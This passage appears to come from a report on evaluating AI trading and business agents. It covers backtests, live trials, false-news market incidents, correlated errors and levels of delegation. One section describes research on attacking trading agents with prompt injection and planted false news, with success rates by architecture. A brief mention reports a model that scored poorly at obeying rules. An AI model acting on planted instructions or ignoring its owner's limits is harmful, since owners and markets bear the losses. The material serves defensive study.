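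Wang also tested the individual decisions by replacing the share in each purchase or sale with a random one from the same industry on the same day, 1,000 times. An agent with no skill should do better than half of these random versions on average, and the agents did better than 54%. The shares they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days, so they tended to sell too early.

The headlines didn't help much either. All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with favourable news, and the agents gave news as their reason for 29% of decisions. Yet when Wang removed the headlines from agents running on two of the models, their returns changed by an average of only −0.3 percentage points (interval −3.4 to +2.7). Swapping headlines between companies made no clear difference to returns or decision quality. The agents without headlines had slightly larger losses in their worst week.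 An agent's explanation that it bought a share because of the news is therefore poor evidence that the news improved its choice.

One likely reason is that the agents often traded too late. Many of their trades came much more than an hour after a headline, and by one hour the remaining price movement was already too small to measure. Von Beschwitz and colleagues had found that prices responded to news scores within five seconds.

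The agents were better at carrying out instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky, the average share of its money in stocks was 30.3 percentage points lower than with the ordinary prompt, and the share was lower in all six comparisons. The largest drop in the account's value was 9.4 points smaller. The rule did not measurably improve the return, and plain instructions to hold cash at all times helped in 2022 but hurt in 2020. The owner can check immediately whether an agent keeps enough cash, but can only find out later whether the policy was wise.

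The study has important limits. Wang is its only author, and it is a preprint that has not been formally peer reviewed. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and all used one general prompt, without tools or long-term memory. They made weekly decisions about 56 large American companies, whose prices respond to news especially fast. An agent that trades shares in small companies or has private information could do better. Some experiments were also small, including the one on cash, which used only nine shares and funds.

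### What live trading shows

A live trial rules out both look-ahead and memory, because the outcomes do not exist yet when the system decides. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, called Agent Market Arena. Four agent designs, each running on five language models, made one decision a day with simulated money. They traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether from 1 August to 30 September 2025. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents could trade profitably and often beat buying the asset and holding it.

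Their headline result is a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla. The Sharpe ratio measures return in relation to risk:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (average daily return − daily risk-free return) / standard deviation of daily returns.

The risk-free return is what a safe investment earns, and 252 is the number of trading days in a year. An investment that beats the risk-free return by 0.1% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. A ratio of 6.47 would be extraordinary if it lasted.

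| Tesla, August and September 2025 | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 46.88% | 6.00 | 6.34% |
| InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 | 40.83% | 6.47 | 4.38% |
| TradeAgent with GPT-4.1 | −38.72% | −5.38 | 38.72% |

Tesla's shares rose so fast that just holding them gave a Sharpe ratio of 6.00. The winning agent's returns fluctuated less, but it made less money than holding the shares would have. The same language model in a different agent lost more than a third of its money. Across all four assets, the agents earned more than buying and holding in 23 of 80 combinations of agent, model and asset. Sixteen of those 23 were on BioMarin, the only asset whose price fell, so an agent could beat buying and holding there by staying out of the market.

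The period was also very short. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is approximately

√((1 + *s*²/2) × 252/*T*),

where *T* is the number of trading days and *s* is the Sharpe ratio before multiplying by √252. With 42 days and *s* = 0.41, this is about 2.5, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 1.5 to 11.5. The gap of 0.47 between the agent and holding Tesla is small by comparison. Even a full year leaves a standard error of about 1. This agrees with Wang, who found that the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide.

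Picking the best of many results adds to the problem. If 80 agents had no skill (true Sharpe ratios of zero) and their results were independent, the highest Sharpe ratio among them over 42 days would still average about 5.9. That figure is too high for Agent Market Arena, where results were not independent because many agents traded the same asset on the same days. But someone who reads only about the winner can't tell how much of its ratio came from picking the best result.

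In a broader test, *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 language models manage a portfolio of 15 American shares and cash for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. The models also bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcome of events. All 21 made money on the shares, between 1.78% and 6.25%, as one would expect if most of them simply held shares in a rising market. GPT-4.1 had the best Sharpe ratio on the shares, 2.64 with a standard error of about 2.3, but lost 33.69% on Polymarket. Seventeen of the 21 models lost money on Polymarket, and success in one market barely predicted success in the other.

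Yu and colleagues argue that the agents were not guessing at random. Their test recalculated the returns as if each agent had held its portfolio from several days earlier. If the decisions were random, using old ones should do no harm, but longer delays generally reduced the returns. The evidence from the shares is weak. A two-day delay slightly improved the return, and the formula also leaves out more days as the delay grows, which lowers the total in a rising market even if the decisions are random. The evidence from Polymarket is better. Most agents lost money there, so leaving out days should have reduced their losses, yet the delayed portfolios did worse. The agents were probably responding to events, but most of them still did not make a profit.

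Newer trials have used stronger models but have not settled the matter. In *LiveMACE* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models traded shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money for about 30 days in spring 2026, which is too short to rank them by return. The trial also scored how they worked, a more direct way to judge decisions. GPT-5.4 scored highest for tool use, at 0.894 out of 1, but only 0.634 for obeying rules, compared with Gemini's 0.872. An organisation therefore can't assume that every model follows written limits as well as Wang's cash experiment might suggest.

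In the largest trial, 3,505 agents traded 12 highly speculative tokens for 21 days with real money, which customers supplied in the cryptocurrency Ether (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*). A second group traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the second lost money. These findings are fairly credible because the researchers were reporting poor results for systems their own laboratory had built. However, the first group ran on an older model, Qwen3-235B, and traded in a market that has little in common with the market for large company shares.

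*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent figure. Its simulated account, which ran on fixed fallback rules without the language models' judgement, gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%, although the account also had a larger fall along the way. Jia and colleagues tested the versions that used language models only on past market data. The 34.5% may be some evidence about their rules for choosing shares, but it is not evidence that a language model can invest well.

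*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation for these mixed results. It describes a live contest with simulated money that began in November 2025, and reports that models that can explain financial concepts well often miss important events or reason poorly about them when they have to trade. None of these trials covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the question remains open for them.

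### Management decisions in simulated companies

Most organisations want help with decisions about customers, stock and staff, which have no public prices to check against. Researchers can test such decisions in a simulation, where they can run the same situation again with a different decision and compare the results. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary questions about finance with three such simulations. The researchers tested up to nine ways of building an agent, using four language models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

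The first exercise uses 423 cases from material that business students use to prepare for consulting interviews. The agent receives a problem, such as a company's falling profits, and questions a language model that plays the interviewer and reveals facts only when asked about them. Another model grades the conversation from 0 to 10 for structure, use of numbers, business sense and communication. Average scores ranged from 6.29 to 8.28, and the grading instructions describe an 8 as the level of a consultant with minor faults.

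These grades come close to measuring the quality of a decision, because they depend on how the agent used the available information. They agree fairly well with human judgement. Three people graded 500 of the conversations, and the model's overall score was within one point of their average in 85% of cases. In a smaller check, though, people gave lower scores than the model. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the client, so a persuasive recommendation could score well and still fail in practice.

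The second exercise, the Beer Game, is a classic simulation of a supply chain. The agent runs a shop for 25 weeks and decides each week how much to order. Each unsold unit costs 0.5 a week to store, and each unit a customer is waiting for costs 1. Early in the game, demand jumps from 100 units a week to 400, while orders take about three weeks to arrive. A shop with 400 units in stock and 100 arriving each week would be 500 units short after three weeks, even if it ordered more on the first day. A player who responds to the shortage every week and forgets the orders already placed will order the same goods several times and end up with too much stock.

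Total costs ranged from 19,400 to 56,100. A group of DeepSeek-V3 agents that discussed each decision had the lowest cost, but the same method had a cost of 54,700 when it ran on GPT-4.1. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, five of the seven methods had the same cost of 46,700, which suggests that they placed the same orders despite their different designs.

In the third exercise, the agent plans the work of a consulting business. It chooses how many staff to keep, which projects to accept, when to schedule them and how much risk to take. The simulator then runs the plan with random events, such as a client extending a project. Total earnings ranged from 2.90 million to 8.16 million. A good plan can earn little by chance, and the earnings were published without margins of error, so readers can't tell how much chance affected them.

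Methods that answered questions well did not reliably make these decisions well. With GPT-4.1, the method that scored highest on easy calculations, at 96.3%, earned the least in the project simulator. The method that did best in the consulting interviews earned the second least. A firm that chooses an agent because it passes finance exams or gives polished advice could therefore choose one that plans badly.

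The results also compare agents only with one another, and not with human players or a simple ordering rule, which are the comparisons a manager would most want. One agent earned 8.16 million in the simulator, more than the other agents, but it is unclear whether an experienced manager would have done better or worse. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that agents are ready to make important business decisions on their own.

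### What an organisation can measure itself

An organisation can collect better evidence about its own agent than any of these benchmarks provide. One way is to make the agent record a forecast with every decision and to score the forecasts later. "This customer may leave" is too vague to score, whereas "there is a 60% chance that this customer will cancel within 90 days" is precise enough. A common measure is the Brier score:

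Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose 20 of 100 customers cancel. A forecaster who gives every customer a 20% chance scores 0.16. An agent that gives 25 customers a 60% chance, 15 of whom cancel, and the other 75 a 7% chance, 5 of whom cancel, scores about 0.11. Its forecasts contain real information about who will leave.

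The record has to include the time of the forecast and the data that the agent used. Otherwise, a test of the agent on old cases can include information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast, which is the look-ahead error found in careless backtests. For example, a customer database may have a field for why a customer left, which staff fill in only after the cancellation. Overwritten records cause a similar problem because they show the customer's latest details instead of those the agent saw.

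Acting on a forecast can also make it harder to tell whether the forecast was right. If a manager visits every customer whom the agent expects to leave and half of them stay, the forecasts may have been wrong or the visits may have worked. To find out, the firm can choose some of the flagged customers at random and not visit them. The firm loses some customers this way, so the method makes sense only where the loss from one missed visit is small.

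Wang's comparison with random choices also works outside trading. Suppose an agent picks 50 sales leads to phone, and the firm phones another 50 chosen at random from companies of the same size in the same region. If 12 of the agent's leads buy and 5 of the random ones do, the gap is about 1.9 standard errors, so luck remains a plausible explanation. With 200 leads in each group and the same proportions, the gap would be 3.8 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to luck.

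Such a test shows that the agent can find people who will buy, but not that the phone calls made them buy, because the agent may have picked customers who were about to order anyway. To measure the effect of the calls, the firm has to select some of the agent's picks, again at random, and not call them.

The most useful comparison is usually with how the organisation already works. A cautious first step is to have the agent record what it would do while staff carry on as before. This is safe and quickly reveals absurd decisions, but the firm sees only the results of what staff decided. If staff refuse a customer credit that the agent would have granted, the firm cannot find out whether the customer would have paid, as it can when staff grant credit that the agent would have refused.

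To find out whether the agent decides better than staff, a firm can assign cases at random to one or the other. It has to decide beforehand what it will measure and for how long, so that nobody can stop the trial when the results happen to look good or pick the one measure that improved. The same agent can decide differently on the same facts, so it is also worth running it several times on a sample of cases. If it approves a loan in only three runs out of five, a good result on that loan is weak evidence of good judgement.

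None of these methods works well for a decision that a firm makes only once, such as whether to buy a competitor. The firm can still record the information the agent had, the alternatives it compared, its estimate of the chance of success, and what would have changed its recommendation. Directors can then judge the decision on the information available at the time, however the purchase turns out. But they can't determine from a single case, however well documented, whether the agent is good at buying companies.

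## False news, and many systems acting on it at once

An AI system can make a sensible decision that does harm because its information was false. For example, it may sell a company's shares because a news feed wrongly reports that the company has gone bankrupt. The false report may be an honest mistake, an old story with a new date, or planted news, meaning false information that someone published to make AI systems act on it. The harm can be much greater when many systems read the same report, because they may all sell at once.

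### Honest mistakes and old stories

In April 2025 a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett of the White House's National Economic Council whether President Trump would consider pausing his new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multi-trillion-dollar market swings* describes what followed. At about 10:11 a.m., an X account with about 1,100 followers posted that Trump was considering a pause. Larger accounts repeated the claim, the television channel CNBC showed it in a banner, and Reuters published a headline that cited CNBC. The White House denied the report, and CNBC and Reuters issued corrections. Between 10:08 and 10:18, the value of American shares swung by $2.4 trillion.

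CNBC and Reuters made an honest mistake. The person behind the original account claimed to have passed on information from "trading desks" but would not elaborate, so it is unclear whether someone misheard Hassett or invented the story.

A well-documented case of old news being mistaken for new is the United Airlines story of 2008. On 10 December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the airline's parent company, UAL, was filing for bankruptcy. In September 2008, a link to that article appeared among the popular business stories on the website of the Florida newspaper the *Sun-Sentinel*. Google's program for collecting news visited the page at 10:17 p.m. Pacific time on 6 September and found no such link. It returned 19 minutes later, found the link and followed it. According to *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), the article had no dateline, but the page displayed the date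 7 September 2008, so Google indexed the article as new.

On Monday 8 September, an employee of a financial information company found the article while searching the internet for recent bankruptcies. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened next.

| New York time | Event | UAL share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The employee sends a summary to Bloomberg's financial news service | $11.85 |
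| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg's terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading in the share | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

Software and people both contributed to the mistake. The article gave UAL's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12, so anyone who compared the two prices could have seen that something was wrong. The companies involved later blamed each other. Tribune, which owned both newspapers, said it had asked Google months earlier to stop collecting stories from its sites in this way, which Google denied (Los Angeles Times, 2008).

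The correction did not undo all the damage. Nasdaq let the trades stand, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, so people who had sold at $3 kept their losses. Four other large US airlines lost between 26% and 32% of their value at the worst moment, although the false story wasn't about them. Carvalho and colleagues also used movements in the stock market, airline shares and the oil price to estimate what UAL's shares would have been worth without the false news. The shares did not return to that level until the seventh day after the episode. The economists tested several explanations for the delay and found no evidence for any of them.

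### The false tweet of April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell for about two minutes. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report within minutes, according to a Reuters story in Daily Maverick (2013), and prices recovered. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

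Estimates of the loss range from $121 billion, in WatersTechnology's *2013 Review*, to $200 billion, in the Scientific American blog post *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf*. Reuters put it at $136.5 billion, which International Business Times explains as a 0.93% fall in the value of the companies in the S&P 500, which were worth about $14.6 trillion. The Associated Press's own story, published in the Press Herald, gives $134 billion.

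These figures measure the fall in the market value of shares, not the amount that investors lost by selling. If a company has a billion shares and the price drops from $50 to $49, its market value falls by a billion dollars even if only a thousand shares changed hands. The Associated Press confused this fall with sales when it wrote that investors had unloaded $134 billion worth of stocks. Investors who did nothing recovered their losses within minutes. Those who sold near the bottom lost money to those who bought from them.

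Computers probably did not start the fall, although people often cite this episode as a case of computers acting on a false story. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, quotes Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex. Hunsader found that the first high-frequency trading firms to react, which use computers to trade within fractions of a second, did so 15 seconds after the tweet. A program that read the tweet would normally have reacted in thousandths of a second, but 15 seconds is long enough for a person to read twelve words and place an order. Hunsader concluded that people sold first and that computers joined in once prices moved.

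Others disagreed. Joe Saluzzi, a trader and critic of high-speed trading, told the Associated Press that computers may have sold in response to the tweet itself, and the founder of an online broker said the selling was too fast to have been done by people. A third possibility is that people briefly stopped buying while they read the tweet, and programs sold in response to the lack of buyers. Ron Brown, who ran Thomson Reuters's machine-readable news service, said the service left out Twitter because so much of the material was noise.

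Hunsader's timing is the most specific evidence, and it suggests that people sold first. Computers very probably made the fall faster. By his count, a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds. A market can therefore be vulnerable to planted news even if few of its programs read the news, because programs that only watch prices will follow whoever trades on it.

### False instructions and false evidence

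Someone who wants to manipulate an AI system through its news feed can plant two kinds of text. One contains instructions, such as an order to disregard the owner's rules. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The other contains no instructions, only a false report of an event that would be a good reason to trade if it had happened.

False news is harder for the system to reject than a command hidden in a news story. News stories don't normally contain commands, so a developer can tell the language model to treat everything in the feed as information and never as a command. A filter can also look for text that addresses the model. A false report can get past both defences because it reads like ordinary news. The owner has asked the agent to act on important news, so an agent that sells after reading a false report of fraud is doing what the owner asked.

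The words of a report also don't determine whether it is true. Suppose a feed contains 100 true and 10 false reports of scandals, all written in the same style. A filter that reads only the text and blocks 80% of the false ones will also block about 80% of the true ones. The fund avoids eight bad trades but misses about 80 true stories it wanted. To do better, the system needs information from outside the story.

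*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how much the difference between instructions and evidence matters. The main agent made a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent received prices, technical indicators and news for one of 15 American shares, and answered with an order to buy, sell or hold. The researchers recorded this answer, planted a text in the news, and asked again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. When they repeated the question 150 times with nothing added, the answer never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

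The study covered about 10,000 simulated decisions. In the main comparison, false news changed 62% of 3,750 decisions and planted instructions changed 14% of 3,000. In a quarter of the instruction tests, the planted instructions were meant to make the agent misuse tools it did not have. Without those tests, the figure for instructions rises to 16%, still far below the 62% for false news. The rate for false news varied by company, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. In a separate test with invented events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the false story implied.

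A low score for prompt injection therefore does not show that an agent is safe from planted news. Changing only how one false claim was presented cut its success rate from 100% to zero, which suggests that the agent was reacting to how the report sounded.

Wang and Saxena also ran one false text of each of five types through several arrangements of agents, on eight shares.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed by false news |
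|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst, then a risk reviewer, then a trader | 28% |
| Three specialists, an aggregator that combines their views, then a trader | 9% |
| Three analysts who debate for two rounds, then a trader | 74% |

In the arrangement with an aggregator, specialists judged the company's finances, its share price and the mood of the news separately, and the trader received a cautious summary instead of the raw story. The debating analysts exchanged views about the story until they seemed to agree, and the trader took their agreement as confirmation. The false story appeared in at least one agent's output in every run of all three group arrangements. The traders in the better groups declined to act on it, although their groups had not detected that it was false.

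The study's main weakness is that it relies mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that was never among the strongest. Wang and Saxena argue that private investors would choose a fast, cheap model because news loses its value quickly. They also tested other models. On five selected texts and five shares, false news changed 65% of decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 44% by the larger GPT-4o and 45% by GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers. In another test, 12 texts that had worked well on the main agent changed between 46% and 72% of decisions by four models from three companies. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to one small model, but none of the models tested was among the strongest of autumn 2026.

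The test conditions may have made the agents look better or worse than they would be in use. In the main test, a marker identified the planted text as adversarial, which should have made it easier to reject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked text but changed its decision in 46% of trials when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. The test may also have been harder than real use, because no genuine report about the same company contradicted the false one, as one soon would in a real feed. The study did not test people for comparison, and the events of 2008 and 2013 show that people believe false news too.

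The study replayed two months of prices and, despite its title, did not measure a crash. Each piece of false good news led an agent with $20,000 to spend, half of it borrowed, to place orders worth about $16,000. On average, agents that received repeated false good news ended up with $1,309 more than they would have had without it, mostly because one of the six shares rose steeply. An owner who looked only at the account balance would have had no reason to suspect that someone else was choosing the trades.

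### Defences and the time they take

A system can check a report's provenance, a verifiable record of where the information came from. In 2008, a program that required the original publication date would either have found that the story dated from December 2002 or found no date and held it back. For a company announcement, an agent can look for the matching document in the regulator's public database. The look-up is quick, but an agent that relies on it can't act on true reports that come out before any official document exists, and those are often the most valuable to a trader. Provenance also identifies the publisher without showing that the report is true, as with the false tweet of 2013, which did come from the Associated Press's account.

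Independent confirmation would have caught that tweet. Suppose an alarming report is as likely to be true as false. A second newsroom that does its own checking would repeat 80% of such reports if they were true and 10% if they were false. If it repeats this one, the probability that the report is true rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%.

If the second newsroom copies the first, it repeats true and false reports equally often, and the probability stays at 50%. In April 2025 a program that counted outlets would have found the tariff story on both CNBC and Reuters, but Reuters was relying on CNBC. A program therefore has to trace each report to its origin, which is difficult when journalists don't name their sources.

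Confirming a news story takes minutes or longer. In 2008, the first denial on Bloomberg came 19 minutes after the share price began to fall. Share prices can respond to news scores within five seconds, so if the news is true, a fund that waits for confirmation will usually sell after most of the fall.

The cost of waiting can make it reasonable to sell on a report that is probably false. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100,000. If the report is true and the fund waits, it loses $20,000. If the report is false and the fund sells, it loses $5,000 by buying the shares back at a higher price. With a probability *p* that the report is true, selling is better on average when

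20,000*p* > 5,000(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above 20%. Many funds can make this calculation at once, and a story that most of them doubt can still cause a sharp fall.

A third defence is to trade smaller amounts on unconfirmed news. The fund could sell a quarter of its shares immediately and the rest only after confirmation. If the report is false, the fund loses $1,250 instead of $5,000. If the report is true and the price falls before confirmation arrives, it loses $15,000 on the shares it kept. The limit works even when a false story has passed every other check. The surrounding program should enforce it, because a language model that treats the story as true may also treat it as grounds for an exception.

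Wang and Saxena measured only one of the defences they propose, the arrangement with an aggregator. It needs several calls to a language model, which can take seconds to minutes. The agents traded only one of the eight shares when no false news was planted, so the results can't show whether the aggregator would also have led the trader to ignore a true and urgent report.

These delays matter most to fast traders. A manufacturer that screens its suppliers can spend a day confirming a report of forced labour and lose very little. Such an organisation rarely has a good reason to let an agent act on a single unconfirmed story.

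Exchanges can halt trading as a defence. Nasdaq's halt in 2008 gave everyone 83 minutes to find out that the bankruptcy story was old, but it began seven minutes after the price reached its lowest point.

### Why more systems may not mean fewer errors

Whether a market with thousands of AI systems is safer than one with a few depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. One system's mistakes can offset another's, but this is less likely if their errors are correlated, meaning that the systems tend to be wrong in the same cases and in the same direction.

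Suppose *N* systems each estimate how much a share is worth after a news story. Each system's error has the variance *s*, a measure of how widely the errors spread around zero. Any two errors have the correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*²:

(1/*N*²) [*Ns* + *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*] = *s*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

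If *r* is 0, a thousand systems reduce the variance to a thousandth of *s*. If *r* is 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.5005*s*, about the same as two independent systems would. With this correlation, three systems already reduce it to 0.67*s*, and a million would not reduce it below 0.5*s*.

Testing each system separately doesn't reveal the danger of many systems making the same mistake at once. A thousand trading agents might each sell by mistake on 1% of days. If their errors are independent, about ten sell by mistake on a typical day, and other traders can easily buy the shares. If their errors are perfectly correlated, all thousand sell by mistake on the same days, about one day in 100. Each owner measures a 1% error rate in both cases.

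The correlation can also change from day to day. On a quiet day the agents read different stories about different companies and make unrelated mistakes. On a day when one false report reaches all of them, their errors have a common cause. A value of *r* measured over a calm year could therefore be much too low for such a day.

Correlated errors can also do harm outside financial markets. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses 5% of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, a reliable borrower has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being refused by all three. If the banks all use the same model and rules, the chance rises to 1 in 20. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns of this kind of outcome, in which shared weaknesses in models deprive some households or businesses of a service.

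The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared system can do harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, firms hire from the same group of applicants, and each can use either a common algorithm or its own less accurate evaluators. If two firms both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the firm that hires second must take the next name on it. With its own evaluators, the second firm may find a good applicant whom the algorithm underrated. Under some conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet when both use it, they hire worse people on average than if neither did. This can happen without a crisis or false news. The result is mathematical, however, and does not show how often real firms are in that position.

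### Whether shared models endanger markets

Financial authorities apply the same reasoning to trading. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, argued in a 2024 report quoted by Investment Executive that using the same AI models and data sources could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated and so amplify stress in markets. If many funds respond to a story by selling, the price drops, other programs react to the drop, and there may be few investors left with a different view who are willing to buy. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, says such effects could arise even if each system does what its owner intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Automated decisions could also move deposits and investments quickly,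 leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

Dependence on a few suppliers is a related concern, which the Financial Stability Board has urged authorities to monitor, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). If thousands of funds use one company's model, a fault or a change in that model could affect them all on the same day. Using different suppliers would help with such a fault, but perhaps less with planted news, since the same false stories misled models from three companies in Wang and Saxena's tests.

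The warnings became more frequent in 2026. In March the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In April the Bank told Parliament that it was running simulations to look for herding that could amplify a sell-off (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that trading agents might need new regulation because they could react in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, raised the possibility that agents might also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

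These are mostly arguments about what could happen. The committee itself thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is limited at present. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, 80% of the firms that completed it in full said they used agents to support decisions that people controlled. On a separate question about agents that act, 46% said they had some that could do so within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

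Officials also give other dangers from AI at least as much weight. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, connects recent advances in AI mainly with cyberattacks, operational failures and reliance on common technologies and providers. It mentions that recent incidents have illustrated the difficulty of controlling groups of agents, but it does not report a market fall caused by them. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) reports that the head of the Financial Stability Board stressed cyber risk in his August letter to the G20 governments.

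Some experiments suggest that language models would make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested language models in classic laboratory experiments on herding. Participants trade one after another, and each has a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier participants did. Herding means ignoring the hint and following the others. The models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than people had, so Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. The models could still be induced to herd when instructed to maximise profit in cases where following the others was the profitable choice.

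This is good evidence against the idea that language models simply copy a crowd. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to a shared false report. In the laboratory each trader had a different hint, so traders who used their own judgement brought different information into the market. If a thousand agents read the same false headline, they could all sell even if each ignored the others and relied only on its own information. The authorities' concern about common models and data applies to this case, which the Federal Reserve experiment was not designed to test.

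Other evidence on how similarly AI systems behave is mixed. In the supply-chain simulation by Yang and colleagues, most of the agent designs built on one model apparently placed the same orders, but repeated runs of a single model diverged in the backtest in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. This random variation lowers *r*, but it may matter little when a story is so alarming that nearly every run leads to the same order.

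Von Beschwitz and colleagues came closest to measuring this in a real market. They found that prices moved only slightly and briefly when many traders received the same mistaken news scores. The mistakes mostly concerned minor news, and enough other traders were reading the articles themselves to push prices back. UAL's shares had likewise recovered from $3 to about $8 before the exchange halted trading and before the denial appeared, presumably because some people doubted the story or thought the price was too low. If nearly everyone in a market used similar agents, there would be fewer such buyers.

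The effect on the share price also depends on how many agents are deceived and how large the company is. If a thousand deceived agents each placed a $16,000 order, the orders would total $16 million. The market for Apple's shares could easily absorb that, but the market for a small company's shares might not. Wang and Saxena did not model how these orders would move the price, and they inferred from tests of single agents that thousands would react together. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, are studying such interactions directly in Project Logos, where AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

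A single firm can do little to measure the correlation, because it would need to know what its competitors' systems decided on the same days. The Financial Stability Board's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* page announces 12 sound practices for adopting AI, including testing, management oversight and incident handling. These can help each firm reduce its own errors, or *s* in the formula. To estimate *r*, a regulator would have to collect decisions from many firms, including what their agents did in the few minutes after a false report.

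## What is handed over when a decision is delegated

An organisation delegates a decision to an AI system when the decision takes effect without a person judging the case. People may still have chosen the system, written its instructions and set its limits. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to refund customers whose goods arrive broken. The owner has decided what happens when goods are broken, but the agent decides whether a scratched lamp counts as broken. If the agent sends the refund before anyone looks at the case, the owner has delegated that decision.

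### Levels of delegation

Since the 1970s, automation researchers have graded systems by how much they may do without a person. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), contains the best-known scale. It has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Five levels are enough to describe most business systems.

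| What the system may do | When a customer asks for a $200 refund | If no employee responds | Rough place on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply information | It shows the order and the delivery record | No refund | 2–3 |
| Recommend | It also suggests paying $200 | No refund | 4 |
| Act after approval | It prepares the payment and sends it once someone approves | No refund | 5 |
| Act unless stopped | It announces the payment and sends it an hour later | The customer gets the money | 6 |
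| Act alone | It sends the payment | The customer gets the money | 7–10 |

The largest step is from acting after approval to acting unless stopped, because it changes what happens when nobody is checking. If the manager is ill for a week, a system that acts unless stopped pays all the refunds that would otherwise have waited for approval.

Systems that act alone differ in how much they report afterwards. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, places a spam filter that reports how many messages it has removed at level 7. Apps that update in the background and show this only if the user checks are at level 8. Unreported decisions are harder to correct because someone first has to discover them.

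Parasuraman and his colleagues also pointed out that one system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, lets a language model search for scandals and summarise them by itself, but says its staff decide whether to sell.

### Formal and real authority

A manager who has to approve every action may still control very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. It uses a model to explain how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

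A manager can choose one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look alike to her and to her subordinate. She finds out what each is worth with probability *E*, and he does with probability *e*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because it is worth something to her and some of the other projects would do serious harm. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Leaving out the cost of her time, she gains on average

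*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

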